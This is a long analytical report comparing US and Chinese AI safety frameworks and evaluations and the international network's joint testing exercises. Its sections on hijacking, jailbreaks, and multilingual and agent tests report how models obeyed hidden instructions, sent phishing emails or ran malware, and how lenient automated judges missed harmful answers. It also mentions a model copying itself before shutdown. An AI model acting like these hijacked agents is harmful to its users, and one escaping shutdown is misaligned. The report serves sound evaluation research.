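NIST and TC260 do not appear to have published a crosswalk of their frameworks. A rough attempt with three items from TC260's version 2.0 gives an idea of what one would look like:

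| TC260, version 2.0 | Closest NIST item | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and systems have circuit breakers | Manage 2.4: the organisation can override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use | NIST's item assumes the switch will work, while TC260 is worried about AI escaping human control |
| Five risk grades, based on scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use | Map 5.1: the organisation estimates the likelihood and size of each impact | NIST has no common grades |
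| Extremists could obtain weapons knowledge through models that retrieve documents | No specific item in the main framework, but a 2024 supplement on generative AI lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information as a risk | Neither document says how much help is too much |

The first row may be the most misleading because it looks like the best match. An American company could satisfy the NIST item by showing that staff can shut down a chatbot and know who is responsible for doing it. That would not show whether a more capable model would try to copy itself elsewhere before it was shut down. In the second row, a Chinese official who asked for a system's grade could get an American company's own estimate of harm, on a scale the company had invented. The third row comes closest to shared terms, since both governments have named the same danger.

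More generally, NIST arranges its framework by what an organisation should do, while TC260 arranges its own largely by what could go wrong. A single risk in TC260's framework may therefore fall under all four of NIST's functions, and TC260's warnings about ideological security would have no natural place in any of them.

Crosswalks also go out of date. TC260 has already replaced version 2.0, and NIST's planned revision could remove the counterparts of some Chinese items on wider social effects. Crosswalks now also need an entry for the term "AI" itself, because President Trump ordered the government on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Elsewhere, "superintelligence"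 usually means a system far more capable than any human, so a Chinese translator could easily mistake a NIST guide to ordinary chatbots for a guide to such systems.

### From safety institute to competitor

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in 2023. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) says its guidance supports the responsible design, development and use of advanced AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute and gave it a mission closer to industry and national security. By March 2026, NIST's briefing listed five focus areas for CAISI, including tracking strategic competition with China on AI and shaping the international environment in favour of American AI.

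CAISI's testing grew. By May 2026, when it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI also chairs a task force on AI and national security whose members include the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. These arrangements give CAISI access that few foreign testers are likely to get, but much of what it learns is confidential.

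Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, national security agencies will work with CAISI on a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities, according to Asia Society. The benchmark will determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages developers of such models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but they can decline. On 3 August the White House said it had finished a voluntary testing framework. It did not release the document or the metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

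In June, officials also reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports while the government carried out the order. CAISI still released assessments of two Chinese models in July, GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, Kimi K3. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that it has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. The government dismissed one director within days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the news agency that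 the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

NIST has continued to publish guidance, including the November draft on uplift. Foreign institutes can still follow how NIST thinks tests should work, but they now see much less of what American evaluators find.

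### Can a competitor be a technical partner?

The centre's own description would give a Chinese official many reasons to be wary of working with it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's tasks include evaluating "adversary" systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". A government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards". Asia Society considers the centre indispensable for serious talks about testing but politically awkward as a formal counterpart, because its expertise is closely tied to assessments of Chinese companies.

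The usual reply is that nobody has to trust CAISI's motives if they can check its work. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long and includes appendices on methods. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so if a laboratory in Beijing reran the public tests and got a very different score, it would have grounds for a complaint that doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Shanghai AI Laboratory is no more neutral than CAISI, but its results are useful to foreigners because they can be checked too.

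I think this reply is right about individual results, but it doesn't cover the choice of which results to publish.

An agency that tests two equally good models on ten benchmarks will find its own country's model ahead on about five by chance. If it publishes only those five, a foreign laboratory can rerun every one, get the same scores and still wrongly conclude that the model is better. The July reports raise a milder version of this worry, since a reader who sees only assessments of Chinese models can't tell how American models would do in the same assessments.

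AI 800-2 offers part of a remedy, because evaluators who follow it write down their objectives and choose benchmarks before they run any tests. They could publish that plan in advance and then report every result, but the draft does not require them to. It also does not address foreign laboratories' lack of access to closed American models.

### Hidden questions and classified thresholds

Some secrecy in testing has an ordinary technical purpose. If developers train a model on a benchmark's questions, its score may reflect memory rather than ability. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that it built with the centre. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that Scale held the data back so that models would not have seen it. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes NIST's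 AI Technology Evaluation programme, which also grades models on data that developers don't have.

A foreign institute can still use a test whose questions are hidden, because it can read how experts wrote and reviewed them, look at a few examples, and learn the marking rules and the number of attempts. Scale has reported that its best models answered roughly 67% of the DualChem questions correctly, and a chemist abroad can at least form an opinion of what that score means. The institute could also build its own hidden set to the same specification and check whether open-weight models rank in the same order on both.

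A foreign government can learn much less from a classified threshold. Publishing the score at which the US government becomes concerned could reveal what American defences can withstand, or what American hackers can already do. The score also means little without the test tasks, because "60% on a secret test" could describe a dangerous model or a harmless one. But publishing the tasks might show a rival which weaknesses the United States considers most serious.

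Even a list of the models above the threshold could help others estimate where the threshold is. Suppose a Chinese laboratory ran its own cyber test on four models. If the American list included the two that scored 55% and 63% but not the two that scored 41% and 48%, the laboratory could guess that the threshold was around 50% on its own scale. Its test would not match the secret one exactly, but each new model on the list would improve the estimate. American officials therefore have a reason to withhold the verdicts as well as the test.

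This makes it almost impossible for other countries to accept results from the classified part of American testing. A Chinese regulator could not tell whether a model that passed in Washington would pass its own test, and an American official could not explain why a model had failed. Staff who know the answers might also have to avoid the subject in talks, which would hinder a new technical channel.

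The surrounding procedure is less sensitive, and NIST already publishes guidance on much of it. Classified work can also produce something outsiders can use. Since 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. According to Asia Society, the agency and the company also developed a classifier to detect dangerous nuclear requests, and its methodology is going to other developers through an industry group. Those developers can use the safeguard without seeing the classified information behind it, but they have to trust the government that it detects the right requests.

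## American and Chinese evaluations of each other's models

Between September 2025 and July 2026 CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models, the last of them with its British counterpart. Shanghai AI Laboratory published two rounds of tests that included American models. DeepSeek-R1-0528 seems to be the only model that both sides tested on the same benchmarks. It scored higher in CAISI's tests than in the laboratory's on all three shared benchmarks, which include Cybench.

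### What CAISI found

CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models, using 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

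| Published | Chinese models | American models compared | Main capability result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | DeepSeek behind on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40.0% on Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
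| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models | 17 of 32 steps in a network attack on average, against 28.5 |

To estimate how far a model lags behind American ones, CAISI combines the model's results into one ability score and looks for an American model with a similar score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro had a 20% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 78% chance. CAISI acknowledges that, by DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old.

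CAISI usually runs the Chinese models itself. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights, put them on rented servers and used the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the installation. CAISI says in its GLM-5.2 report that it also downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers. Kimi K3 was an exception because Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The two institutes ran only a selection of tests on it because of how the model was hosted.

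Even CAISI's own scores for the same model vary slightly. It gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a standard error of 0.9 points. In the Kimi K3 assessment later that month, UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24%.

### Hijacking, jailbreaks and political narratives

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. In CAISI's simulated tests, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. This result doesn't generalise to all Chinese models. Ten months later, another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried ever worked on it. It also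 held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI's software kept refining, although American closed models held out longer still.

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests even with a jailbreak, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. When CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks without openly malicious wording, it never refused.

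CAISI also tested whether models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. According to iHLS, a security news site, CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did. With a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

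A Chinese developer can hardly do well on both CAISI's political test and TC260's content test, because an answer that avoids harming the "national image" may be one that CAISI counts as a party narrative. CAISI left the political test out of its three evaluations in 2026, which makes those reports easier for a Chinese laboratory to use.

### Tests and monitoring in China

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets "red lines", outcomes nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", early warnings. The lines depend on where a model is deployed, who might misuse it and what it can do. Under the framework, a developer should add safeguards and restrict deployment once a model crosses a yellow line, and suspend development or deployment if it crosses a red one. CAISI mostly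 reports how far a Chinese model is behind an American one, while the Shanghai laboratory asks whether any given model is too dangerous, so their findings are hard to compare even when both are right.

The laboratory tested 18 models in seven areas of risk for the first *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

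The second round, in February 2026, included a harder hacking test called PACEbench, with 32 simulated environments. Seventeen have one vulnerable machine each, seven have several machines, five require a chain of attacks, and three have a working firewall. Each model gets up to five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280 and Alibaba's Qwen3-max with 0.190. Two other American models scored below Qwen3-max: Gemini 3 Pro with 0.161 and xAI's Grok 4 with 0.012.

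The second *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* states in its text that no model got past a firewall, but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 in its table with 0.333 each for that part, or one firewall out of three. These points count towards the totals. Without them, the top two models would keep their places, but MiniMax-M2.1 would fall from 0.153 to 0.086.

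The scores for chained attacks also do not fit the stated rule, which gives one point for success and none for failure. With five environments, every score should be a multiple of 0.2, but the published scores include 0.067 and 0.133. The laboratory probably gave partial credit without describing it. A foreign reader can find such problems only because the laboratory published the formula and the separate scores.

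Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, tracks models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In the first results, for the third quarter of 2025, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on a test with 31 jailbreak methods. Concordia AI thus reached much the same conclusion as CAISI about American safeguards, using a different test. In 2026 it found that protection against misuse was improving but safety against loss of control was not. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to headlines in its *AI Safety in China*.

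Other Chinese institutes also test models, but they don't always publish the results in a form that foreigners can use. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests of 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models by CAICT, a government research institute. CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low risk and nine medium risk, but anonymised most of its results.

### DeepSeek-R1-0528 in Shanghai and Washington

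| Benchmark | Shanghai AI Laboratory | CAISI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking puzzles | 25.0% | 35.5% | 10.5 |
| GPQA: graduate-level science questions | 69.7% | 81.3% | 11.6 |
| MMLU-Pro: questions on 14 academic and professional subjects | 83.6% | 89.0% | 5.4 |

Chance could explain some of the Cybench gap, but it explains the other two gaps poorly. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so if both sides used all of them, chance should change a score by well under one point.

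The laboratory ran GPQA and MMLU-Pro with the default settings of OpenCompass, a Chinese testing platform. Where OpenCompass's public leaderboard already had a result, the laboratory used that instead, so some of its scores may come from someone else's run. It used DeepSeek's models through the company's web service, while CAISI probably ran its own copies, as it did with later DeepSeek models.

The GPQA score also looks odd because DeepSeek-V3-0324, an older model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, got exactly the same score of 69.7%, or 138 of 198 questions. On a mathematics test in the same table, R1-0528 scored 86.7% and V3-0324 only 53.3%. The match on GPQA may be a coincidence or a copying error. A limit on output length may also have cut R1-0528 off before it reached its answers, which would lower its MMLU-Pro score as well.

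Even a small difference in prompts could explain part of the gap. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, leaving out a short prompt from Z.ai lowered the scores by 5–10%.

For Cybench, the laboratory published the prompt, the limits and a chart of which puzzles each model solved. The chart also shows whether a model failed because it ran out of messages or because it submitted a wrong answer. CAISI's table gives only the total. If CAISI published a matching list, readers could check whether R1-0528 ran out of messages in Shanghai on the same puzzles that it solved in Washington. For GPQA and MMLU-Pro, both sides would have to release the individual answers and the output limit. It would probably be quicker for somebody to download R1-0528 and run it under several output limits than to request this data.

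The gap between Concordia AI's and CAISI's scores may be larger for an American model. In Concordia AI's first monitoring results, the highest Cybench score of any model was 40.0%. GPT-5 was among the models on the platform, and CAISI gives it 73.5%. If Concordia AI ran GPT-5 on Cybench, the model scored at least 33 points lower there than in CAISI's test. CAISI's higher figures for R1-0528 therefore don't show that CAISI exaggerates the Chinese threat, since its methods may produce higher scores for every model.

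### Disputes over fairness

CAISI's headline comparison sets the best American model against the best Chinese one. This suits a government that wants to know who is ahead, but it is less useful to a company choosing a model to download. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only American open-weight model in the first evaluation, and DeepSeek V3.1 beats it on six of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's December 2025 table, losing only on the two hacking tests. Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI had left out DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek had released the same week, so CAISI could hardly have included it.

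The Shanghai laboratory's choice of models, by contrast, helped DeepSeek. In 2025 it tested o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were not their developers' largest models, so DeepSeek's first place on Cybench is less impressive than it looks. The laboratory said it wanted a range of sizes, types and versions, and in 2026 it tested American models closer to the frontier. However, the 2026 list has no DeepSeek model, so the comparison with CAISI's DeepSeek results can't be extended to that year.

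Safeguards raise a similar problem. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without any extra filters, but some of the American models had filters that screen requests for dangerous content, so in effect it compared a model alone with finished products. CAISI responds that anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it without filters, and it warns that tests of Z.ai's own service could give different results. The results therefore fairly describe the risk from a downloaded model, but not from Z.ai's service.

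Results on private test items are harder to judge. CAISI wrote PortBench, a programming test, and keeps it secret so that developers can't train on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified but 34 points behind on PortBench. PortBench may simply be harder, since GPT-5.4 mini dropped just as sharply between the two tests, from 73% to 41%, compared with 74% to 44% for V4 Pro. V4 Pro's drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which, if true, answers the charge of cherry-picking.

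CAISI's results on cost also count against that charge. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported CAISI's September 2025 finding that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. In May 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks and listed this among its key findings.

The national framing came mainly from officials above CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's own disclaimers, quoted by MeriTalk, said that the report did not assert any model's superiority "on any specific task or in general" and that its measurements had known limitations. A Chinese official would probably have read Lutnick's statement first. The Shanghai laboratory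 calls AI safety a "global public good", which is easier for a foreigner to accept, although friendlier wording does not make a score more accurate.

### Open weights and closed models

Because an open-weight model is a fixed set of files, a Chinese laboratory can check CAISI's figures for DeepSeek without sending secret test questions to the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists independent scrutiny and replication among the benefits of open weights. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, and CAISI had examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a few months earlier.

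The same openness lets people remove a model's safeguards, and developers can't recall the copies. For highly capable hacking models, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk". Tse and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models respond to warning signs at lower levels of capability than developers of closed models. So it would be hard to recommend that every country publish its most dangerous models just to make testing fairer.

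The Chinese laboratory can use closed American models only through their developers' web services. A developer can change the model or its filters and receives every question the laboratory asks. CAISI also uses web services for these models, but for capability tests it gets versions without the system-level safeguards.

This can produce two correct but different scores. Suppose a closed model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks without filters, and the filters on the public version block 30 of the 100, including 15 the model could have solved. CAISI would report 60%, and the Shanghai laboratory 45%. The Chinese testers could count the 30 refusals, but they would know only that the model's score without filters was between 45% and 75%.

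Some Chinese models are also closed, including Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao, and CAISI would have the same trouble evaluating them. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and China has introduced export controls on AI, but Concordia AI expects open-weight releases to continue.

Some American models are also open, and CAISI has published scores for one of them, gpt-oss, including 49.5% on Cybench and 71.2% on GPQA. If the Shanghai laboratory ran gpt-oss and R1-0528 with its 2025 settings and both scored about ten points below CAISI's figures, the cause would almost certainly be a difference in method. If only the American model scored lower, CAISI would have a reason to ask for the transcripts.

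## The ten-country evaluation network and its joint tests

In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model's scores on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points between institutes. The institutes shared their code and logs, found the causes and removed most of the gap before the two-month exercise ended. Nobody seems to have reconciled the American and Chinese scores of DeepSeek-R1-0528 in this way. The three institutes belong to a network of ten government bodies, and China is not a member.

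### Ten members and a new name

The US government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its members are the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their priorities included best practices for testing and common approaches to interpreting the results, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024).

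In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but doesn't explain the removal of "safety", which MLex highlighted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). By then the American institute had dropped the word from its own name, and the British one had replaced it with "Security". Britain also became coordinator of the Network, which the United States had been the first to chair.

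Neither announcement mentions China. The organisers did invite scientists from governments outside the Network to the first meeting, so membership has not always been a condition for taking part.

The Network has published three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Models | Who ran the tests | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
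| Early 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Up to 699 safety prompts in each of ten languages |
| Mid-2025 | Two anonymous models for each half | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking | Tasks for agents that use software tools |

### One open model, three institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) used public benchmarks for the pilot, although it thought at least two were already too easy for current models. It was more interested in learning how to test jointly than in finding out anything new about Llama.

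In the mathematics test, GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. Singapore first got 89.9%, while the United States got 96.4% and Britain 94.8%. The logs showed that the institutes had set different limits on answer length and that their software picked out the final answer in different ways. A model gets no marks for a question if it reaches the length limit before giving its answer, or if the software fails to find its correct answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

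That still leaves a gap of 1.6 points between the American and British scores, or about 21 questions if both countries used the full set of 1,319. Since both countries asked the same questions, the gap must come from variation between runs or from some remaining difference in method.

Scores varied more on the reading test, SQuAD 2.0. It uses an F1 score, which rewards an answer for including the right words and leaving out others. The United States got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. This time the gap came from the prompts rather than a mistake. The Americans had spent longer refining theirs, which gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two gave basic instructions. The American score may be closer to what the model can do, while the British score may be closer to what a casual user would get.

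The American institute therefore had the highest score on both tests, with an American model. This adds to the evidence that its methods tend to produce higher scores for any model. However, there were only two tests, and after the corrections the American lead over Singapore in mathematics was tiny.

Only the American institute ran the third test, in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the institute had written all its examples of reasoning in English. Other members of the network suggested working with native speakers.

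### Translation and automated judges

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's instructions. A third language model judged whether each answer from the two tested models was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and then people judged the same answers. On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

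The automated judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help.

The Japanese institute's published results show how this affects a score. On 400 prompts, people rejected 81 of the first model's answers. The judge rejected only 41, all of them among the 81. The model's score was therefore about 80% with human marking and 90% with automated marking. For the second model, the scores were 92.5% and 97%. Relying on the judge would have raised both models' scores and narrowed the gap between them from about 13 points to 7.5.

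Human reviewers weren't entirely reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. In one case, the model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection. The English annotator thought the answer was too vague to be useful to a criminal, but the French annotator disagreed. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them, so the real disagreement between people and the judge could be larger than the published figures.

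Translation sometimes changed what a prompt tested. The Canadian institute translated prompts into Cantonese for Hong Kong readers but judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for a copyright violation.

But Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers rather than to translation or marking. In Japan's own run, attacks that hide instructions in a prompt succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. An institute that tested only in English would have missed the higher rate.

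### Agents and faulty test environments

The third exercise tested agents. The United States again did not take part, although the hacking half used CAISI's version of Cybench. In the other half, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests in which a file or web page contained hidden malicious instructions, and others were so vague that the agent should have asked for clarification. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved acceptably in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%.

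The automated judges did worse than in the multilingual exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people, so an institute couldn't measure its judge's leniency in English and apply the same correction to Mandarin results.

Translating the tools caused another problem. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent searched for someone who didn't exist. On data leaks, one agent appeared about 8 points safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute thinks the agent was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, partly because the translated tools kept failing. It expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A high safety score can therefore result from a broken test or an incompetent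 model.

In the hacking half, the British, European and Australian institutes each varied different settings. The exercise therefore shows more about how much settings matter than about how closely the institutes' results would have agreed. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a larger effect than prompts, tools or token budgets. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier benchmark fell by about 39%, while the other model was much less sensitive. The detailed analysis and the summary of findings disagree on which model was more sensitive.

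Some failures came from faults in the test setup rather than from the models. One task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent's virtual machine could not download a file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser, and each agent failed all ten attempts. That task was one of 79 in the benchmark, so a laboratory with a working connection might have reported a score up to 1.3 percentage points higher for the same model. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one agent's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, though the agents could often have worked around them.

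The Network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise in 2026. The closest thing to one was a test of Kimi K3 that July by only two members, Britain and the United States.

### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of agreement, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should decide on their objective in advance, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and choose settings that suit the purpose. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and estimate the uncertainty. They should report each evaluation separately, with main findings that a non-specialist can follow, and consider different languages and cultures. Most of these points resemble lessons from the joint exercises.

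The members also listed five open questions:

- Should every evaluation start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators with little time or money do first?
- How much should they share?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a complete AI system rather than just the model inside it?

By July, individual members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had published posts on most of these questions, and the Network had finished its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*. This voluntary guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2 and is meant for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests.

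| Step | Main advice | What to document |
|---|---|---|
| Set the objective | Define the ability precisely before testing | The purpose, and what the test leaves out |
| Choose benchmarks | Read the questions; check their difficulty and number, and whether models may have trained on them | What each benchmark measures and why it fits |
| Design the procedure | Mark every model in the same way; prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance | Every change, the reason for it and its effect |
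| Bring out the ability | Adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results from another | The split, and the settings tried and rejected |
| Configure the model | Choose temperature, reasoning effort and safeguards to suit the purpose | These settings and the company hosting the model |
| Mark the answers | Run several trials; check automated judges against people | The number of trials and how the scores are combined |
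| Write the code | Number each version and build it from interchangeable parts | What the code measures and its known limitations |
| Run and debug | Start small; read transcripts; look for cheating, faulty hosting and signs that the model knows it is in a test | Full logs, model and code versions, uncertainty |

The advice to split the questions would be awkward for a benchmark as small as Cybench. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust the prompts and 20–30% for the final score. An institute that kept a quarter of Cybench's 40 puzzles for the final score would base that score on ten. For a model that solves a quarter of the puzzles, the standard error could be almost 14 points, compared with 7 for the full set. Two institutes that kept different puzzles would also be running different tests. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, so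 its members could agree on a different split and all use it.

The guidance would have helped with the dispute over DeepSeek-R1-0528, because each side would have recorded its prompts, output limits and hosting. But the Network doesn't ask evaluators to publish their full logs, only to keep them. In the pilot, the institutes needed each other's logs to find out why their scores differed, and an institute outside the Network has no right to ask for such logs.

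The guidance does not cover how to write new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, of a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and of how much a model helps a person with a task, which are the kinds of test governments most need for judging dangerous models. It does not cover agents either, although many of the practices apply to them. The Network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

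### What evaluators should publish, and what they do publish

The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry, ISED. It says evaluators should publish at least their purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% isn't necessarily better.

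It would withhold methods for getting round safeguards, dangerous technical content such as questions and answers about making weapons, and enough of the test questions to stop developers training on them. The public would get the least detail, "trusted actors" such as governments and evaluation networks would get more, and developers might need to know exactly how testers broke their model. It names members of the Network as suitable recipients of jailbreak methods, while a Chinese institute would presumably get the public version.

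Current practice falls far short of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) introduce a system that collects published test results and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No results for agents included an evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

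Developers and outside evaluators had both reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, developers reported none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators reported 16.6% on average. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

The collection contains a disproportionate number of English-language benchmarks. Part of the data also comes from leaderboards, which often list little more than scores, so some of the missing details may exist elsewhere. A foreign reader who starts from the published score still faces the same gaps.

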